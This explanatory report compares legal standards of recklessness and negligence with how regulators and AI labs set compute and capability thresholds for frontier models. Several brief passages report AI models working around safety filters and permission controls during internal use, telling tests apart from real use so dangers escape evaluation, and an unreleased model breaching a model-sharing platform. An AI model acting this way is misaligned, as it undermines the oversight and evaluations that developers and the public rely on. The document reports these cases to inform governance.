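# How regulators and AI labs decide in advance which development conduct is reckless

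## What makes AI development reckless before any harm has occurred?

In law, recklessness means knowingly exposing other people to a serious and unjustified risk. Lawmakers and AI companies are now trying to decide, before anyone gets hurt, which ways of training, using or releasing an AI model are unacceptably dangerous, though they mostly don't use the word "reckless". Their laws, bills and policies deal with frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) and with catastrophic risks such as mass casualties.

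In May 2025 the US company Anthropic faced a decision of this kind over a new model, Claude Opus 4. Company policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for such work. But in *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the stricter protections. It could hold the model back, release it as usual, or release it with safeguards that might prove unnecessary. It released the model with the extra safeguards. These included programs that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could run without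 any safeguards.

OpenAI made much the same choice two months later. It wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that its new product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would apply the matching safeguards anyway. Several developers did the same in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By September 2026, Anthropic had judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It released the model with safeguards, and its remaining uncertainty was about novel weapons, which take rare expertise.

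Whether a release is careless, reckless or proper depends on what the developer knew about the risks and what it did about them, and the law has separate terms for these cases.

### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

US courts and legislatures take many of their definitions of fault from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its *Restatements of Torts* summarise tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. Its *Model Penal Code* is a template for criminal statutes. Neither binds anyone until a court or legislature adopts it. England's *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) explains that the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its culpability provisions, centred on section 2.02. The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice, for instance, uses the Code's four grades of fault (purposely,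 knowingly, recklessly, negligently) in its *General requirements of culpability* (2022).

Under section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, someone acting recklessly "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that an element of the offence, such as a death, exists or will result. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Someone acting negligently, by contrast, fails to notice such a risk when they "should be aware" of it, and that failure must be a gross deviation from reasonable care. The nature and purpose of the conduct also matter, so a risk that would be unjustifiable for a publicity stunt might be justifiable for a vaccine trial.

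Negligence in tort sets a lower bar. Under the Third Restatement, as Stapleton (2009) describes it, a court presumes a duty of care whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The court then asks whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have. The test does not depend on what the defendant was actually thinking, as Rapp explains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (2008), and the lapse need not be gross.

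Gross negligence has no settled definition. Some lawyers use it as another word for recklessness, while the Third Restatement notes a usage in which it is less serious than recklessness. The most workable definition is conduct that falls far short of reasonable care, whatever the person's state of mind.

Tort law also defines recklessness more broadly than criminal law does. The Second Restatement covers people who know of the danger or know facts from which a reasonable person would see it, provided the risk is "substantially greater" than the risk that makes conduct negligent. The American Law Institute's *Torts* (2010), part of the Third Restatement, superseded those provisions. The 2005 final draft that Rapp quotes sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk or know "facts that make the risk obvious to another in the person's situation", and the precaution they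 skipped must be so small a burden relative to the risk that skipping it shows indifference. A defendant who knew such facts but didn't recognize the risk can therefore be reckless in tort but only negligent under the Code.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Judges decide which activities qualify by considering how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

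The following cases involve the same release and differ only in what the developer knew and did. In each, a company publishes a model, and a year later someone with little training uses it to make a biological weapon that kills people.

If the company tested in good faith but left out a check that a careful developer would have run, and never noticed the danger, that is ordinary negligence. If it ran no weapons tests at all, although its previous model had produced worrying results, a court could call that gross negligence. The court could also find recklessness under the Restatements, because the earlier results made the risk obvious, even if nobody at the company recognized it. A prosecutor relying on the Code would have to show that somebody at the company did recognize the risk. If tests had shown that the model helped novices, and managers read the results and released it without a cheap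 filter, the company would be reckless under any of these definitions.

A company that tested thoroughly, found nothing and added safeguards anyway would not be at fault under any of them. It would owe compensation only if a court classed the release of frontier models as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their possession.

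Real releases fit awkwardly into this scheme because leading developers now publish their worries. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, meaning it could add a good deal to what they can already do. Having written this, the company cannot plausibly claim that it failed to notice the risk. That does not make it reckless, but any argument that it was reckless would depend on the other half of the definition, which is whether the risk that remained after the safeguards was still substantial and whether anything justified taking it.

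A finding of recklessness can lead to punitive damages, which courts seldom award for mere negligence, and often makes an injured person's waiver of the right to sue unenforceable. Yet Rapp found that judges apply the concept inconsistently and often seem to follow moral intuition about who deserves to recover. He would stop trying to describe recklessness and leave it to the judgement of courts and juries. That proposal would give little help to a developer who wants to know in advance which conduct is reckless, though on Rapp's evidence the existing definitions don't help much either.

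### The Hand formula

The best-known measure of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier, and one of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller tore a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat if anyone aboard had noticed the leak, but its attendant had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended.

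As Hand reasoned in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the owner's duty depended on three quantities. A person fails to take due care by omitting a precaution when

B < P × L

P is the probability of the accident, in this case that the barge breaks away. L is the loss if it happens. B is the burden of adequate precautions, which includes more than money. Hand remarked that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since the bargee has to go ashore at times.

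Hand put no figures into his formula, but invented ones show how it works. If a $10,000 precaution would prevent a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $3 million loss, the expected loss is $30,000, more than the precaution costs, so skipping it is careless. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $3,000, and a reasonable person may skip the precaution. P is the probability a careful person would have estimated beforehand, even though the barge later sank.

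The Third Restatement's test for recklessness uses the same comparison but requires a much wider gap between B and P × L, and it adds a knowledge requirement. Rapp reports an objection from the tort scholars James Henderson and Aaron Twerski that a person who runs a tiny risk could be reckless under this test merely because the precaution would have cost almost nothing. The Model Penal Code avoids that result by requiring a substantial risk. The two approaches may give different answers for dangers that are improbable but enormous, because it is unclear whether a small chance of a huge loss is "substantial".

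### Before or after harm, by rule or by standard

None of these definitions of fault requires harm to have occurred. Fault depends on a person's relation to a risk at the time they act. In a tort suit, however, the victim's claim depends on the harm, so the court almost always judges the conduct in hindsight.

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a government can require safety practices in advance, it can penalise companies that fail to follow them, or courts can award damages once somebody is hurt. Damages work badly for catastrophes. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds that amount. Victims may also struggle to trace an injury to a particular model, and a lawsuit can take years. Judging conduct in advance avoids these problems, as well as hindsight bias, the tendency to see a disaster as more foreseeable than it was.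 But it relies on predictions, whereas a court judging afterwards can consider what actually happened.

Whichever moment a legal system chooses, it can use a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard, such as "drive carefully", requires someone to judge each case. Rules are predictable for developers and easy to apply, but they prohibit some harmless conduct, permit some dangerous conduct and go out of date. A standard can be adapted to the circumstances, which van der Merwe and colleagues consider an advantage of tort law where technology changes quickly. However, developers may learn what the standard required only after they have acted.

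To explain why he needed a standard, Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees. He found no general rule in them and concluded that there could be none, since the danger varies with the weather and how crowded the harbour is. He then decided the case with something close to a rule: in conditions like those in the wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. Standards often become more like rules in this way as cases accumulate, but there are hardly any cases on frontier AI yet.

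### Misses and false alarms

Anyone who decides in advance which conduct is reckless can make two kinds of error. A miss is classing dangerous conduct as acceptable, and a false alarm is classing acceptable conduct as dangerous. Both terms refer to the risk at the time, not the outcome. If a regulator approves a release that carries a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the approval is a miss even if no catastrophe occurs.

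With evidence of a given quality, a stricter standard produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff with Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking than earlier ones, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its filters, accepting that they would keep blocking some harmless requests. Governments face the same tradeoff on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

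Better tests would reduce both errors at once, but current tests are more likely to err by missing a danger. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a bad result is of danger. OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations show only a lower bound on what a model can do, since further training or better prompting might reveal more abilities. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

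### When conduct comes up for judgement, and who judges

A developer makes risky decisions at several stages. During training and testing, it creates abilities that nobody has yet measured. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may already have been negligent, even though it has not released the model.

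The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff work with the model. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 at this stage and found it working around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Release then exposes the public to the model's risks. After release, the developer responds to incidents, and its knowledge keeps growing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development, according to the CBS News report *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A developer that could not have foreseen a misuse in March may know about it by April, and leaving the model unchanged is then a new decision, made with that knowledge.

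The developer is nearly always the first judge of its own conduct, and often the only one before release. Outside auditors and testers may check its work, as the evaluation group METR did for Mythos 5.1. Regulators and other officials sometimes intervene. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Courts are usually the last to judge a developer's conduct.

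Few regulators or AI labs ask directly whether a developer is being reckless. Most AI frameworks instead use standards that are easier to check, including compute thresholds, capability thresholds, and deployment criteria. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. Deployment criteria are the conditions for releasing a model or using it internally.

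Each of these substitutes can differ from recklessness. A developer can be reckless with a model that falls below every threshold, and crossing a threshold does not establish whether a developer is reckless. For example, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the company's own "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The remaining substitute is a legal standard of care, which is based on what a reasonable developer would have done. It is the closest of the four to the original question and by far the hardest to measure.

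## Which developers and models do the rules cover?

Compute is the easiest of these substitutes to measure, and lawmakers use it to decide which developers must follow the rules. They count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and a bill in the US Congress would do the same. The three states and the bill add financial thresholds, so that bigger companies have more duties.

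### Counting the operations

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a formula that appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training, including repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

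Training Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, takes about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold and below the US one. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also places the first model below the EU threshold and the second above it.

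Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. One of the Commission's examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at half of their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The Commission accepts either method, with an error of up to 30%. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

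After the first large training run, developers usually train the model further by fine-tuning it on smaller, selected datasets and by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. Both the EU and the US rules add the computation for this later training to the total. A model that took 9.5 × 10^24 operations in its first run would cross the EU threshold after another 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The EU count also includes computation used to generate private training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and research that only adds to the staff's knowledge.

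The EU normally treats a company that modifies another's model as the developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the modification alone would have to exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold. Dangerous modifications can be far cheaper. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from openly available models for a few hundred dollars or less.

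### The European presumption

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this class covers models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

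The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing they will use before the main training run begins, so a notification can be due before the model exists.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, along with technical details such as the model's size and training methods. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A developer whose model the Commission has designated on its own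 initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The argument most likely to succeed is that the model is no longer near the frontier. The European Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 would have a reasonable case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it holds that the model still poses the risk and that safeguards are part of how the developer must manage it.

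Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases publicly.

### Revenue and spending thresholds

The three US state laws share a template and use the same thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and most of the Illinois duties start in January 2028.

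The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, keeps the same compute threshold, though the draft prints it as "10✖26", apparently a typo for 10^26. It creates two tiers based on a company's finances over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer must have both earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the corresponding figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

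A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would therefore not count as large under any of these US texts, however dangerous its model. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and a yearly AI budget of $200 million would count as large in all three states but not under the federal bill, because it would have spent only $600 million in 36 months. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford paperwork and audits, but a poor one to whether it might cause a catastrophe.

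South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Jie, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, 2026). Its training compute threshold is 10^26 operations in total (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The model must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

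When the law took effect, South Korea believed that no existing model met these conditions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which the US company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train. If that is right, compute alone cannot explain why no model qualified.

### What compute measures well and what it misses

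The best reason to use compute to decide which models the rules cover is that developers know roughly how much they have booked even when there is no model yet to test. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, which correlates with performance on benchmarks.

A compute total is harder to dispute than a judgement about capabilities, because a developer can document it with records of which chips it used and for how long. Outsiders often have to estimate it. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, it gives no figure. A regulator that relies on compute therefore needs honest reporting or access to the developer's records.

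High compute thresholds also exempt small firms. Epoch estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and Anthropic has suggested that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Few start-ups or university groups can spend that much on one model.

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute was known. Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with more than four times its actual compute. The method is noisy, and it erred in the other direction for Llama 3.1 405B, so these cases only suggest how much difference better training can make.

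Distillation widens the gap. A developer trains a large "parent" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller one, which acquires some of the parent's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total.

The thresholds also exclude the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models such as o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user who pays for more of this computation can get better answers from the same model. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may therefore differ considerably in what they can do. Epoch did not estimate o1's training compute from its scores because of this extra computation.

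Specialised models can fall outside the rules entirely. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none publicly disclosed. Even a much larger one, such as a model that designed only toxins or viruses, would probably not be covered, because the EU provisions apply to models that perform a wide range of tasks and the US texts apply to models designed for general use.

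All these weaknesses cause the rules to miss risky models. Compute thresholds also cause false alarms when a developer uses a lot of compute inefficiently and ends up with a mediocre model. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, concludes that compute does not reliably predict risk and that South Korea should stop using it as a criterion. It recommends that the country's AI safety institute test models after deployment instead. Those tests would give better evidence about each model, but only after the developer had decided to release it.

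Toh and Jain would still let a high compute total bring a model under stricter rules, but a low total would not exempt it, and tests of dangerous capabilities would matter most. The EU comes closer to this by allowing the Commission to designate models below its compute threshold, although the Commission has to notice them first.

### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 operations, and the group could not rule out another 22. Only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative.

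More recent figures are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If the central estimate is right, more than 50 models are now above the EU threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch's projection excludes unannounced models and does not count later fine-tuned versions separately. The EU should eventually have better numbers, since the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

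### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating companies instead of models, for instance by covering every company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research. Much of the danger a developer poses depends on its security, its research methods and its managers' willingness to act on bad test results, which affect everything it builds. A company could not escape such a rule by distilling a large model into a small one, or by running the model for longer when people use it. The rule would also take account of research that improves training methods, which the EU count excludes.

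One objection to a spending threshold is that spending tracks danger even less closely than compute does. A company might spend billions on advertising systems that could never help anyone make a weapon, while a small firm might do serious damage by modifying an openly available model. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, which is presumably why the US texts count affiliates together. Supporters could answer that the most capable models are expensive, so a spending threshold would cover most of the companies that build them first. Lawmakers would still need a rule about models to cover the small firm.

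The US laws combine the two approaches, using compute to define who is a frontier developer and money to set how much the developer has to do. The US House of Representatives bill comes closest to regulating companies, because outside assessors would examine a very large developer's governance as well as its handling of particular risks.

### Moving the lines

In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add other measures such as benchmarks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according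 to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

EU lawmakers amended the AI Act on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's overview *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amendments did not change the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

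South Korea sets its threshold in a decree that accompanies its Act, so the government can change it without a new law. The three US states set theirs in statutes, so the legislature ordinarily has to amend them. Under the federal bill, an official in the Department of Commerce would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and could raise them but not lower them.

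Whether a threshold for training computation should rise or fall depends on its purpose. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. The federal bill is meant to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better methods let developers reach the same dangerous abilities with less computation, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering them. The bill requires the official to consider such efficiency gains, but only Congress could lower the threshold in response.

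Compute is a rough guide to the possible size of the loss in Hand's formula, but it doesn't show which precautions the developer took or how burdensome they would have been. Crossing a compute threshold therefore subjects a developer to scrutiny but doesn't establish fault.

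## When does a model count as dangerous enough to need extra safeguards?

Unlike a compute threshold, which can apply before a model exists, a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. Leading developers set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, the written policies they use to assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

### From a harm scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons starts from a scenario in which someone with a science degree but no weapons expertise wants to make and release a known pathogen. The worry is that most people like this have been stopped by a lack of skills, and that a model could supply those skills.

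Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then describes the ability that would make the scenario more likely. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy doesn't define "significantly" or "serious".

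Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build a biological weapon without letting them build one. Developers use substitutes, such as written questions about virology and trials in which people attempt part of the work with and without the model. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked participants to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%. The groups were small, and a written plan doesn't show whether someone has the practical skill to grow and spread a pathogen.

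Someone then has to judge whether the results amount to significant help. A plan that scores two and a half times as high could matter a great deal if poor planning stops most would-be attackers, but it might hardly matter if they mostly fail in the laboratory. In May 2025, Anthropic could not determine whether its model had crossed the threshold, so it acted as though it had. Under the current policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, make the final decision.

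The last step is to choose safeguards that fit the scenario. For this threshold, Anthropic uses a set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It includes the content filters and weight security that came with Claude Opus 4, exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards). Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, reasoning that a biological attack would more likely come from one of many users with a working jailbreak than from an employee who stole the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet the requirement.

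### How three companies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human help. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs them during development too.

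The word "sufficiently" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance required, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Several US legal texts set a much lower threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under those texts without counting as High under OpenAI's policy.

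Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, a model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to a measure of risk than the others, because expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. But the framework gives no figure for that harm. DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on its tests so it can respond before a model reaches the level.

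The baseline can matter as much as the adjective used to set the threshold. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor might find a small increase in danger every time, even as the total increase became large. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

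Anthropic changed that threshold in May 2026. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the current wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, in a well-funded team's project. But the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new wording is more precise about the expertise the model must supply. It requires a larger contribution from the model but also covers less destructive weapons, so models could cross the threshold either more or less often than before.

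Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU rules. The new document also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

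### Classifying a model when the tests are inconclusive

A clean test result is only weak evidence that a model is safe, so it matters a great deal what a developer does when it is unsure. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold for extra safeguards. It said fixed tests could miss new dangers or set off alarms too early.

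Anthropic already had trouble with fixed requirements. The first version of its policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous ability. Anthropic later acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that some hadn't used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. It also stopped automatically requiring ASL-3 safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, because it decided that the original threshold for that ability didn't warrant them.

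Requiring an affirmative case leads to precautionary classification, in which a developer applies the safeguards because it can't rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent. In February 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity by treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High without definitive evidence that it could automate attacks from start to finish.

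Six months later, OpenAI faced the same question about its highest level, Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

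OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended automated monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, including in training. It was also dealing with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It announced the model's release two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026).

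In this case precaution worked as intended. OpenAI tightened its controls nearly four weeks before it was sure that it needed them, and the later tests confirmed its suspicion. But the controls had a price. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). And even the company's highest classification delayed the release by only a matter of weeks, because under the framework a Critical model may be released once OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient. (What a developer has to show at that point is the subject of the next section.)

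### Why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

A developer that already has the required safeguards can treat an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold. This was harder at Anthropic's higher thresholds, because the matching safeguards might be beyond what any company could build in time. If they were, the same precaution would mean stopping work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

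In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

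Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where they were clearly close to a threshold but tests could not establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, for instance, a model might pass every quick test, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. The company could learn more from longer laboratory studies, but developers might release stronger models before the results came in.

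The old design also had an incentive problem. The more a developer has to give up when it declares a threshold crossed, the more reason it has to find that the model falls just short. Ambiguous results make that finding easier to reach, and the people deciding may not notice that the incentive is influencing them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy loosened the link between a threshold and what the company must do. For each threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier.

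Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving highly capable models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions before continuing. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor can't make a strong case for safety, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

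Critics answered that the rewrite broke promises others had relied on. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old commitment, or a legislator who saw less need for a law because of it, had no say in ending it. Anthropic had also offered the policy as an example for others. The critics argued that a commitment to stop is valuable precisely because it binds the company when stopping is expensive, and that a company that withdraws it as that time approaches shows it was never very committed.

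I think the critics are right about part of this.

Ambiguous tests are a good reason to change how a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they don't explain why the developer should do less once it has. The case for doing less depends on the argument about competitors, which would apply even if the tests were perfect.

### A threshold for faster AI research

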